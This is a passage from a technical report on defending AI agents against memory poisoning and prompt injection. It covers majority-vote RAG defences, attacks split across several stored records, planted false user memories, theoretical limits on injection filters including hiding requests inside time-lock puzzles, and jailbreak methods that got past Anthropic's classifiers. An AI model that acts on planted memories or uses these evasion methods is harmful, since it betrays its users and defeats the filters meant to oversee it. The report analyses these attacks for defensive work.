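A-MemGuard's judge reads every path in the same prompt, so text in a poisoned path might influence its verdict on the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense designed to limit this kind of influence in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, an application fetches passages from a knowledge base and gives them to the model along with the question, much as an agent does with its memories.

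The RobustRAG defence has the model answer the question several times, each time from a different passage or small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A malicious passage can completely control the answer from its own group but has no effect on the answers from other groups.

With multiple-choice questions and one passage per group, RobustRAG can combine the answers by majority vote. Suppose the application retrieves *k* passages and the attacker has inserted *k*′ of them, pushing out the same number of legitimate ones. Among the *k* − *k*′ legitimate passages that remain, let *v*₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

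*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′.

The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, which is too few to catch up. This holds whatever the malicious passages contain, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence. It guarantees only that the leading answer among the legitimate passages wins, so the final answer is correct only if that leading answer is correct.

Free-form answers are harder to count because two passages can lead to the same answer in different words. If three legitimate passages lead to three wordings of the right answer, a simple count gives each wording one vote, and two identical malicious answers win. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that occur in enough answers. The model then answers the question again from those keywords alone.

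Xiang and colleagues test whether an attacker could change such an answer. They first divide the keywords into three groups by count: those that will pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, those that cannot reach it, and those the attacker can push either way. They then generate an answer for every combination of keywords from the third group and take the worst answer. If there are too many combinations to try, they count the question as having no guarantee.

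RobustRAG was mainly tested with one malicious passage among ten. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary RAG application. For 38% of the questions, the answer was guaranteed to stay correct under any attack within the assumed limit. For many others, the answer was usually right but not guaranteed. Two existing kinds of attack that had succeeded over 90% of the time succeeded about 10% of the time against RobustRAG.

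The guarantee assumes a given number of malicious passages among those retrieved and does nothing to keep that number low. Xiang and colleagues argue that for web search the number is usually small, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. They also say that useful legitimate passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

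### Two poisoned records lose and three win

Suppose the user asks the email assistant where to send a tax return. The assistant retrieves five notes, gets an address from each one separately and takes a majority vote. All the legitimate notes give the accountant's real address, and all the poisoned ones give the stranger's.

| Poisoned notes | Votes for the accountant | Votes for the stranger | Result |
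|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Right address |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Right address |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Stranger's address |

With two poisoned notes, the three legitimate notes have a lead of 3, which is greater than 2, so the guarantee holds. With three poisoned notes, the lead is only 2 and the attacker wins. If there are two poisoned notes but one of the legitimate notes mentions the accountant without giving an address, the vote is tied at two each, and the guarantee fails even though most of the notes are legitimate.

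The number of attempts an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of notes. Hermes, for example, stored a planted note in 20% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and every time with GPT-4o. If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs an average of five attempts with Claude to plant one note and 15 to plant three. With GPT-4o, three attempts are enough to plant three. Sending another email takes a stranger almost no effort, though each one gives the user another chance to notice.

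Sometimes the agent adds votes for a planted note by acting on it. If it sends one document to the wrong address and saves a record of doing so, the next vote may include both the planted note and that record. In a shared memory, one person could also add many agreeing records through ordinary questions, as in MINJA. Dong and colleagues recommend strong user authentication, which would make this harder.

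A group of planted records may still leave traces that a single one does not. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, the information stored about a record, while existing defences examine only its content. Three notes about a new address would look suspicious if they all came from one sender within an hour, even if each one sounded plausible. An attacker can respond by sending the emails over several weeks from several accounts, which takes more effort but no new technique.

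### When few legitimate records exist

Comparing more memories seems to make attacks harder, but only if the additional memories are legitimate. Wei and colleagues found that when A-MemGuard compared eight memories instead of two, the final attack success rate on health records fell from 42% to 4%. In the tests by Sunil and colleagues, however, retrieving more records made MINJA more successful, because the additional ones included planted records.

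Let *k* be the number of records the agent retrieves and *g* the number of legitimate records in memory that answer the question correctly. If the agent ignores irrelevant records and the attacker's records all agree and rank highest, the attacker needs

min(*g*, ⌊*k*/2⌋) + 1

records to win the vote, where ⌊*k*/2⌋ is half of *k*, rounded down. With five retrieved records and plenty of legitimate ones, this gives three. If only one legitimate record exists, two poisoned ones win, and if none exists, one is enough. Retrieving 50 records instead of five would not change the last two figures.

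*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, adapted A-MemGuard to its own agents. When there is only one record, there is no consensus to compare it with, so the adapted version skips the comparison and lets the agent use the record unchecked. A developer could have the agent reject such records instead, but the agent would then also reject the first thing a user tells it about any new subject.

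Attackers can therefore look for subjects the user has not discussed. Someone who has used the same accountant for years may have many notes with the right address but none about where to send documents for a property sale.

Comparing memories can also fail without an attacker. If the user really changes accountants, the new address conflicts with every older note. Under a majority vote, documents will keep going to the old address until the newer notes outnumber the older ones. Giving newer notes more weight would fix this, but it would also help the stranger, whose note is new too.

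### Harm that no single record contains

The poisoned notes in these votes all give the wrong answer. An attacker can instead divide a harmful message into parts that contradict nothing and only do damage together. *MemPoison*, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues rather than the attack of the same name described earlier, separates three levels of memory poisoning:

- *Visible:* one record is openly harmful, such as a false claim that a company now publishes its software through an address the attacker controls.
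- *Harmful jointly:* one record mentions that the company has two publishing systems, another that the newer one is faster, and a third gives the attacker's address as that of the newer one.
- *Harmful on a cue:* one record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on a monthly financial report.

Gao and colleagues generated 12,760 test cases from 100 scenarios, then reduced them to 1,227 through automatic filtering and human review. The poison arrives through the user's input, the output of a tool or a message from another agent. They ran each case on ten models, once with the poison and once without. The ASR here, which they call the behavioural corruption rate, is the share of poisoned runs in which the response matched the attacker's target. The table gives averages across the models for some of the defences.

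| Defence | Visible | Harmful jointly | Harmful on a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| LLM judge before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Combined defence | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check stopped about 90% of the visible attacks that had worked without it, a little over half of such joint attacks, and nearly two-thirds of such attacks that wait for a cue. Accuracy on unpoisoned tasks stayed close to 94% with every defence in the table. The combined defence, which filters records before storage and adjusts their ranking at retrieval, did well against all three kinds of attack. But Gao and colleagues wrote the cases in advance and did not adapt them to any defence, so an adaptive attacker could probably succeed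 more often.

A joint attack can fail even after it is stored, because the agent usually has to retrieve all its parts together. Favouring reliable sources did almost nothing against visible attacks but stopped two-thirds of joint ones, probably because losing one part is often enough to make the attack fail. Across the defences that act before storage, 39% of joint attacks got into memory but failed because the agent did not retrieve every part. When it retrieved all of them, the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

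To confirm that the harm came from the combination, Gao and colleagues removed records and measured how much the response changed. Let Δᵢ be the change after removing record *i*, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing records *i* and *j* together. They define the interaction between the two as

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

To calculate the interaction between two planted records, add the effects of removing each one alone and subtract the effect of removing both, counting a full restoration of the correct response as 1. If an attack needs both records, removing either one restores the response, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It is 0 if the records have separate effects that add up, and −1 if they are copies that can replace each other, because only removing both restores the response. The measured average for joint attacks was 0.18, which is well below 1 but suggests that the parts depended on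 each other. Removing all the planted parts turned 89% of the corrupted responses back into clean ones.

A-MemGuard would probably have trouble stopping an attack split across several memories, because it derives each reasoning path from one memory at a time. The path from each part is harmless and agrees with the others, so the judge has no outlier to remove. The agent then receives all the parts in one prompt and combines them. RobustRAG, with one passage per group, would be harder to attack this way, since no part by itself leads to the attacker's answer. But an assistant that never reads two notes together loses much of the benefit of a memory. It could not, for instance, combine a note about the user's travel dates with another about a deadline.

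*MemIncept*, presented at ICML 2026, automates the search for records that work together. The attacker sends the agent ordinary-looking queries and needs no access to its model. An evolutionary search improves the whole set of queries at once. One part of the search tests whether the queries lead the agent to the attacker's goal, and the other moves them closer in meaning to questions that later users are likely to ask. The second part should help with the weakness Gao and colleagues found in joint attacks, since records close to the victim's question are more likely to be retrieved together. According to the abstract, the attack succeeds about as often as openly malicious records do but is difficult for automated filters and human reviewers to spot.

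### False memories about the user

A check that compares memories can also miss a single invented preference if the user has never said anything on the subject. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which a document or web page makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. The false memory might be that the user likes a certain brand, or always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside server. The attacker never sees the assistant's memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

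If *S*, *R* and *U* stand for success at storage, retrieval and use, then

P(attack succeeds) = P(*S*) · P(*R* | *S*) · P(*U* | *S*, *R*).

For the storage stage, one LLM proposed ways of presenting the false memory inside a document, and another explained why attempts failed. The goal was a single pattern that the attacker could reuse with many documents and false memories. For retrieval, an LLM reworded each memory to bring its vector closer to those of questions the user might later ask, without changing its meaning.

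Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models would store false memories, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents ranged from news articles to legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing 15 of the 200 memories meant to affect an agent's actions.

*Hidden in Memory* tested the later stages in new conversations without the original document. False memories led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The preprint gives this as a share of cases in which the agent retrieved the memory, but the ICML 2026 abstract gives it as a share of cases in which the agent stored it. The figures for the whole attack don't have this ambiguity. When a separate memory system managed the notes, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour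 as intended in 41% to 74% of conversational tests and up to 66% of agent tests.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences made systems store fewer of the false memories, but not reliably across models or against adaptive attacks. Timing also makes defence harder in systems such as Mem0, where a separate process decides what to store after the assistant has read the document.

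## Why detection fails when malicious and legitimate content overlap

Content filters, LLM auditors and checks that compare memories all depend on some difference between malicious and legitimate content. If that difference is small, detection theory limits how well any of them can tell the two apart. The limit is the same for a trained classifier, an LLM judge or a careful person, because it depends only on how often each text occurs among attacks and among legitimate messages.

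### The widest gap a filter can reach

Let *P* be the probability distribution of the legitimate content that reaches a filter, and *Q* the distribution of the attacks. If the filter blocks every text in a set *A* and lets the rest through, its true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it catches, is *Q*(*A*), and its false positive rate (FPR) is *P*(*A*).

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) writes it as

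TV(*P*, *Q*) = sup |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|,

where "sup" stands for the largest value over all possible sets *A*. The distance is 0 if attacks and legitimate content have the same distribution, and 1 if no text ever occurs in both. The filter's own set of blocked texts is one of the sets in this comparison, so

TPR − FPR = *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

Randomizing some decisions doesn't help, because a randomized filter's error rates are averages of the error rates of deterministic filters. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives an equivalent statement known as Le Cam's lemma: for the best possible detector, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 1 − TV.

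For an invented example, take a company that sorts emails asking staff to do something into four kinds.

| Request | Share of legitimate emails | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Send invoices to a new address | 40% | 45% |
| Log in to read a notice | 5% | 10% |
| Confirm attendance at an event | 35% | 30% |
| Fill in a form | 20% | 15% |

If the filter can use only the kind of request, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which is 0.1. The filter with the widest gap between the shares of attacks and legitimate emails it blocks is the one that blocks the first two kinds, which are more common in attacks than in legitimate emails. It catches 55% of attacks but also blocks 45% of legitimate emails, which no company would accept.

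At a false positive rate of 1%, the bound allows a filter to catch at most 11% of attacks, but this company's best option is to block a fifth of the login notices, which catches only 2%. The distance would be the same if a tenth of all attacks contained a phrase that legitimate senders never use and the other attacks looked just like legitimate mail. A filter could then catch that tenth without any false alarms. The distance therefore sets an upper limit on detection, and at a low false positive rate a filter can get closer to that limit when the difference is concentrated in a few texts than when it is spread over many.

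### When attacks are rare

Such a filter would be even less useful than a detection rate of 11% suggests. If a million messages include 100 attacks, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 10,000 legitimate messages to catch 11 attacks, so about one in 900 blocked messages is an attack. The table shows the most attacks a filter could catch in this case under the bound.

| Distance | False positive rate | Attacks caught, at most | False alarms | Real attacks among the alarms |
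|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 11 | 10,000 | 1 in 910 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 91 | 10,000 | 1 in 111 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

Most alarms are false even at a distance of 0.9, where attacks and legitimate messages differ greatly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) criticises much of the research on these filters for reporting how well they separate attacks from legitimate messages on average, when developers need to know whether detection still works at a low false positive rate.

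A common average of this kind is the AUROC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate item. Guessing achieves 0.5. In an earlier debate over machine-written text, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived a limit on this measure from the same bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.1, no filter can exceed 0.595.

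### A poor filter does not prove that the texts overlap

The bound describes the best possible filter given full knowledge of both distributions. Developers have only examples of past attacks, and the attacker chooses the next ones. If an attacker always sends the same unusual message, the distance is close to 1. A developer who has seen that message can block it with almost no false alarms, but one who hasn't may miss it every time.

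A low detection rate can mean that attacks and legitimate content overlap, or only that the filter is designed to detect the wrong thing. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard and its successor on 8,400 emails in two variants. Both variants had the same professional body, but one included a clause asserting the sender's authority. The older filter had an AUROC of 0.43 and the newer one 0.59, both close to guessing.

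Under the formula above, an AUROC of 0.59 implies a distance of at least 0.09, but the true distance could be much larger. The variants differ in a clause, and a filter trained to look for that clause might separate them well. However, it could also flag legitimate messages, because honest managers assert authority too.

Other filters fail for similar reasons. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed harmlessly worded instructions inside ordinary documents, and three detectors gave them average attack probabilities between 0.003 and 0.07. For one of the three, Protect AI's detector, coherent, harmless surrounding text pushed the score towards zero, while neutral filler of the same length raised it.

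### What additional context can change

"Please send the tax return to this address" is a legitimate request when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger. A filter that receives only the sentence has to treat both the same way, so the distance between the two cases is 0.

Suppose the filter also receives some context *C*, such as who wrote the text *X*, what the user asked the assistant to do, or what authority the sender has. The filter can always ignore *C*, so every decision rule that was available before is still available. The largest gap can therefore stay the same or grow, but not shrink:

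TV(*P*, *Q*) for *X* and *C* together ≥ TV(*P*, *Q*) for *X* alone.

In another invented example, users write 80% of the legitimate requests to send a tax return, and their accountants email the other 20%. All attacks come in emails from strangers. If the filter can distinguish users from outside senders, it can block every outside request, which stops all attacks but also 20% of legitimate requests. The distance therefore rises from 0 to 0.8.

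At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter can block only one in 20 outside requests, so it catches 5% of attacks. With a list of each user's accountants, it could catch every attack without false alarms, and the distance between attacks and legitimate requests would be 1. If attackers took over the accountants' email accounts, the distance would fall back to 0.8. More context can't reduce the distance for a given set of attacks, but attackers can reduce it by changing their attacks.

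Researchers have begun to classify attacks partly by context. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that the security properties of an injection depend on the user's authorised task and the surrounding system as well as on the injected instruction. It criticises defences and benchmarks for treating prompt injection as a single kind of threat. The tests in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* also varied the user's request, authorising the agent only to read in one version and to act in the other. The same email asking the agent to take some action exceeds what the user authorised in the first version but fits it in the second.

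Many detectors have no access to such information. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, tests systems that each receive a single piece of text, keep no record of earlier requests and have no information about what the main model does. This makes the detectors easy to compare, but they can't use most of the information that would help them judge the tax-return request.

The inequality also explains why discarding information can make detection harder. When an agent reduces an email to a short note and drops the sender's name, a later memory check has at most as much information as a check on the original email, and often less. Better software for the memory check can't recover a difference between malicious and legitimate emails if the note omits it.

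An attack can also consist of several parts that each look harmless. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) states the bound for software that monitors LLM agents. If each part is hard to distinguish from normal traffic, a monitor that judges the parts separately can do no better than that small difference allows. This limit doesn't apply to a monitor that examines the combined result, because it compares combined results rather than individual parts. In the paper's experiments, showing the monitor more text was not enough, and detection recovered only when it examined the combined result in a form that revealed the harm.

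Several messages from one source can likewise reveal a difference that a single message does not. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if one text gives a distance of *δ*, then *n* independent texts from the same source give a distance of at least

1 − 2e^(−*nδ*²/2).

If *δ* is 0.1, 500 messages raise the distance to at least 0.84. This could help against a spammer who sends thousands of messages from one account, but it offers little against a stranger who plants a single note or uses many accounts.

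### A separate limit on fast filters

The total variation bound applies even to a filter with unlimited computing power. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a different limit, which can apply even when the total variation distance is close to 1. For some language models, an attacker can write prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

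The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and using many computers in parallel doesn't help much. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the puzzle consists of two numbers *n* and *r*, and the solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and dividing by *n*. The number *n* is the product of two large primes that the puzzle's maker keeps secret. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do the *t* squarings one after another. The maker can use the primes *p* and *q* to replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

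For example, let *n* = 5 · 7 = 35, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes squares 2 ten times modulo 35 and gets 16. Someone who knows them can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 · 6 = 24, keep the remainder 16, and compute 2¹⁶ mod 35, which gives the same result in only four squarings. In a real puzzle, *t* may be in the millions, so the shortcut saves far more.

To hide a harmful request, the attacker starts with a program that makes random choices to generate innocent prompts. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with the encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution unlocks it. Properly encrypted data looks random, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. This model behaves exactly like an ordinary one on nearly all innocent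 prompts, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the weakness.

The result for every sufficiently fast filter has the same form as before:

TPR − FPR ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is now a number that shrinks as the puzzle's security parameter grows. A slow filter could solve the puzzle just as the model does and catch nearly all of these prompts. The texts therefore differ, but a fast filter can't find the difference in time.

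### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the squaring puzzle is slow to solve, which is plausible after decades of study but unproven. The innocent prompts must also be varied enough to carry the hidden data. The filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything. The developer can send prompts to the model and observe the answers while training the filter, but the finished filter has no access to the model's internal workings.

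The theorem's main condition is that the filter must run much faster than the model. Formally, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than *t*^*ε*, where *t* is the model's running time and *ε* is some number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If *ε* were one half, the filter would have roughly a thousand steps when the model has a million. The theorem does not cover a filter that takes half as long to run as the model.

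Most commercial filters use much less compute than the models they protect. A lecture from MIT (2026) presents the theorem with the same condition, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adopts that condition because filters have to decide quickly and with little compute. Ball and colleagues argue that a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would also have to ensure that the filter was safe. But some developers might accept the extra compute needed to run a second model as a judge, especially before a rare and risky action.

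Ball and colleagues also prove results against stronger filters, which can use any practical amount of computing time. These results assume a model that cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that lets anyone send it hidden requests. Another result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, and it depends on a way of marking text that survives the rewriting.

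### Filtering the model's output

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, which have access to the finished answer as well as the prompt. For any ordinary model whose outputs are varied enough, they construct a second model and a standard of harmfulness. The second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the ordinary model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist.

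The standard of harmfulness is called an oracle. It represents the real consequences of an output, which neither the model nor the filter can look up when the filter decides. A business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients is an example of harm that is hard to recognise.

The output theorem does not apply when harm is easy to check. Ball and colleagues say that building an output filter is then trivial, which fits the earlier experiment where a simple program stopped a model from revealing known secrets. The oracle in the proof is even more artificial than the model, because it judges an output by what an extremely difficult hidden puzzle contains. The theorem shows that no method of output filtering works for every possible kind of harm, but it does not show how many real kinds are affected.

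### Is the result too contrived to matter?

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues relies on a model that searches its prompts for puzzles and obeys whatever it finds inside. They accept that this behavior may be contrived. In response to the objection that no company would build such a model, they argue that weaknesses which first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

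This precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular model has the weakness. The theorem proves that at least one vulnerable model exists for each suitable source of innocent prompts. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a later practical test, reports that fast filters leave a similar gap in commercial systems with unmodified models. This weakens the objection, although a practical demonstration doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof does.

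The stranger who asks for a tax return needs no puzzle, and extra computing power would not help a filter recognise the request.

### Does disguise weaken the attack?

One argument for filters is that attackers have to make a text less effective to make it look legitimate. The garden shop's vaguest advertisement passed the spam filter but was harder to understand. Wagner and Soto had to settle for a different kind of damage to get past their intrusion detector.

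The total variation bound gives a precise version of this argument. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the agent does what the attacker wants after reading the text *x*. Imagine a filter that blocks each text with exactly this probability. Its true positive rate is the attack's average success rate, and its false positive rate is how often legitimate content has the same effect. The bound therefore gives

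success rate of attacks ≤ rate of the same outcome with legitimate content + TV(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose the attacker wants the assistant to publish a password, and legitimate emails lead to this once in a thousand times. If the distance between the distributions of malicious and legitimate emails is 0.1, the attack can succeed at most 10.1% of the time. If the attacker imitates legitimate emails perfectly, the success rate falls to 0.1%, the same as for legitimate emails, so the attacker gains nothing.

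This protection disappears if the legitimate content regularly has the effect the attacker wants. If an agent follows 60% of real requests from accountants to send documents, a perfectly disguised request from a stranger can also succeed 60% of the time. The agent sends documents in both cases, and the second is harmful only because of who receives them. The bound also assumes that the filter has all the information that affects the agent's response. If the agent's response depends on the user's task and the filter doesn't have access to that task, an attack can look ordinary to the filter and still work.

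An attacker who exploits a real filter's mistakes, on the other hand, need not weaken the attack at all.

Benchmarks don't always measure whether an attack that gets past the detector causes harm. *PIDS-Bench* deliberately leaves this out and counts an attack as successful if the detector lets it through. This is a reasonable way to measure the detector's errors, but some of those attacks may do nothing to the model it protects.

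### The Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that evading one kind of memory check weakens the attack. The paper studies three agents that share a memory and prepare a company's reports. The attacker uploads a single document that reads like a company policy, and it leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid. The company may then blame the model and retrain it while the document stays in memory, which is the misattribution the title refers to.

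Ahad and colleagues tested 70 poisoned documents, each placed among 90 legitimate ones. They measured success as the share of the three agents' outputs that contained the forbidden identifier. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the poisoned documents raised this share by an average of 69 percentage points, excluding five that had no additional effect.

The check ignores the document's wording and measures how many different kinds of request retrieve it. For a document *m* and the agents' three requests *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the score is the average over all pairs of

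*d*(*qᵢ*, *qⱼ*) · [1 if both requests retrieve *m*, otherwise 0],

where *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two requests. A document that all three agents retrieve gets a high score. The eight legitimate documents they scored all got 0, because no two requests retrieved the same one.

The Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma is a theorem about an attacker who narrows a document's subject until its score falls below the threshold. It states that this narrowing can't raise the attack's success rate, and must lower it unless the rate was already at its minimum. In tests of 25 narrower variants, 11 fell below the threshold, and all 11 lost their effect. Across all 25, a larger drop in the score generally went with a larger drop in success.

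Ahad and colleagues' claim that the result is immune to adaptive attacks is broader than the evidence supports. The paper contains no written proof of the theorem. Its appendix proves only a different one, about whether an auditor can tell a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The published formula also can't produce all the published scores, because the average distance for any three requests is at most 1.5 and the financial documents score 1.54. Different scaling in the software might explain this without affecting the order of the documents.

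How Ahad and colleagues measure success also accounts for much of the result. Success depends on how many agents include the identifier, so a document that reaches fewer agents will tend to score lower. An attacker who needs only one agent, or one conversation about tax, can write a narrow document from the start. It would score 0, like the legitimate ones, and still have its full intended effect. Ahad and colleagues limit the theorem to single documents and accept that an attacker could, with more work, plant several narrow ones, each aimed at a different agent.

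### How the classifiers did on the same documents

The paper on the Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma also tested four safety classifiers that examine text, although the dilemma itself doesn't concern disguised wording. The abstract reports no detections at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results list 508 checkpoints and show no detections for only two classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the agents' final outputs. WildGuard flagged 30% of these outputs and 14% of the documents at upload. Of the 70 documents, 54 both had an effect and passed all four classifiers at every stage.

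Ahad and colleagues then rewrote five of the documents as blunt instructions, without the policy language. WildGuard blocked four of the five, while AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked one each. The policy language clearly helped the attack get past WildGuard, but five examples are too few to tell whether it helped against the other two. The paper doesn't report how well the blunt versions worked on the agents, so we can't tell how much the policy language weakened the attack, if at all.

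Ten documents that never named the forbidden identifier provide better evidence that indirect wording makes the attack less effective. They raised the share of outputs containing the identifier by 50 percentage points, compared with 69 for the whole set. The most indirect documents were somewhat weaker but still worked, and neither AprielGuard nor Granite Guardian flagged any of them.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) also found that what an attacker gives up to evade detection depends on the method. Its detector checks the log of an agent's calls to its memory tool for signs of poisoning. An attacker can avoid such a call by putting the malicious address directly in the prompt, but then loses an important benefit of poisoning memory, which is that the attack persists from one session to the next.

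However, many agents load memories automatically, without calling a tool. An attack that uses this route can persist without leaving a tool call in the log. In one test based on MINJA, the agent read poisoned content in 141 cases, and none of them appeared in the log. The paper calls this evasion viable and recommends the detector only for attacks that go through the memory tool.

### Where detection should still work

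Detection should work well in applications whose incoming data rarely contains instructions. A program that summarises product reviews has little reason to receive a request to send a file, so even a politely worded request stands out. *PIShield* (2025) detects injections from a model's internal representation of the prompt and reports good results even against strong adaptive attacks. Because it looks for instructions in data that should not contain any, it may raise false alarms when the data legitimately contains them. *PIShield* concedes that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often unclear. The internal representation can make a difference between them easier to find, but only if the prompt contains one. The method therefore suits the review program better than an email assistant, which often receives legitimate instructions.

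Filters are also more useful when attacks are common. Suppose one in ten messages to a public chatbot is an attack, and a filter catches 91% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million messages, it catches 91,000 attacks and raises 9,000 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms are real. If only 100 of the million messages were attacks, more than 99% of the same filter's alarms would be false.

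The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what the assistant does with flagged messages. Deleting 1% of legitimate email is unacceptable, but asking the user about 1% of messages may be tolerable. For a person who receives 50 emails a day, that is one question every two days. The user may also be able to supply information that the filter lacks, for example by recognising their accountant's real address.

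A filter can stop attackers who reuse old texts, because a developer who has examples of those texts knows part of *Q*. How long this advantage lasts depends on how many attempts attackers can make and what they learn from each one. For the tax-return request, a list of approved recipients would help most. But with that list, a simple rule can check the recipient before the assistant sends anything, without judging whether the email looks malicious.

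## Making the attacker's search more expensive

A filter that an attacker can eventually beat may still be worth having if beating it takes more time, money or accounts than the attacker is willing to use. Developers try to make filters harder to beat by training them to have fewer weak spots, and by limiting how often an attacker can try and how much each attempt reveals. Much of the best evidence comes from jailbreak filters, which companies have paid people to attack for thousands of hours.

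### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which targets universal jailbreaks. These are methods that get detailed answers to almost every harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need such a method, because making a weapon takes many steps and they can't tell which answers are wrong.

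The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language about permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions and answers for each category of content. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and combining them with known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers learn what to let through. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

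The first version had two classifiers. One examined the user's input. The other examined the model's answer as the model wrote it, updating its estimate after every token and stopping the answer once the estimate passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused many more legitimate requests than later versions. A more practical version raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

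*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a second exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages over seven days. Four of them got harmful answers to the eight target questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later attackers found two weaknesses in this design. Some split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through a long harmless text, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that received only the answer.

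These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

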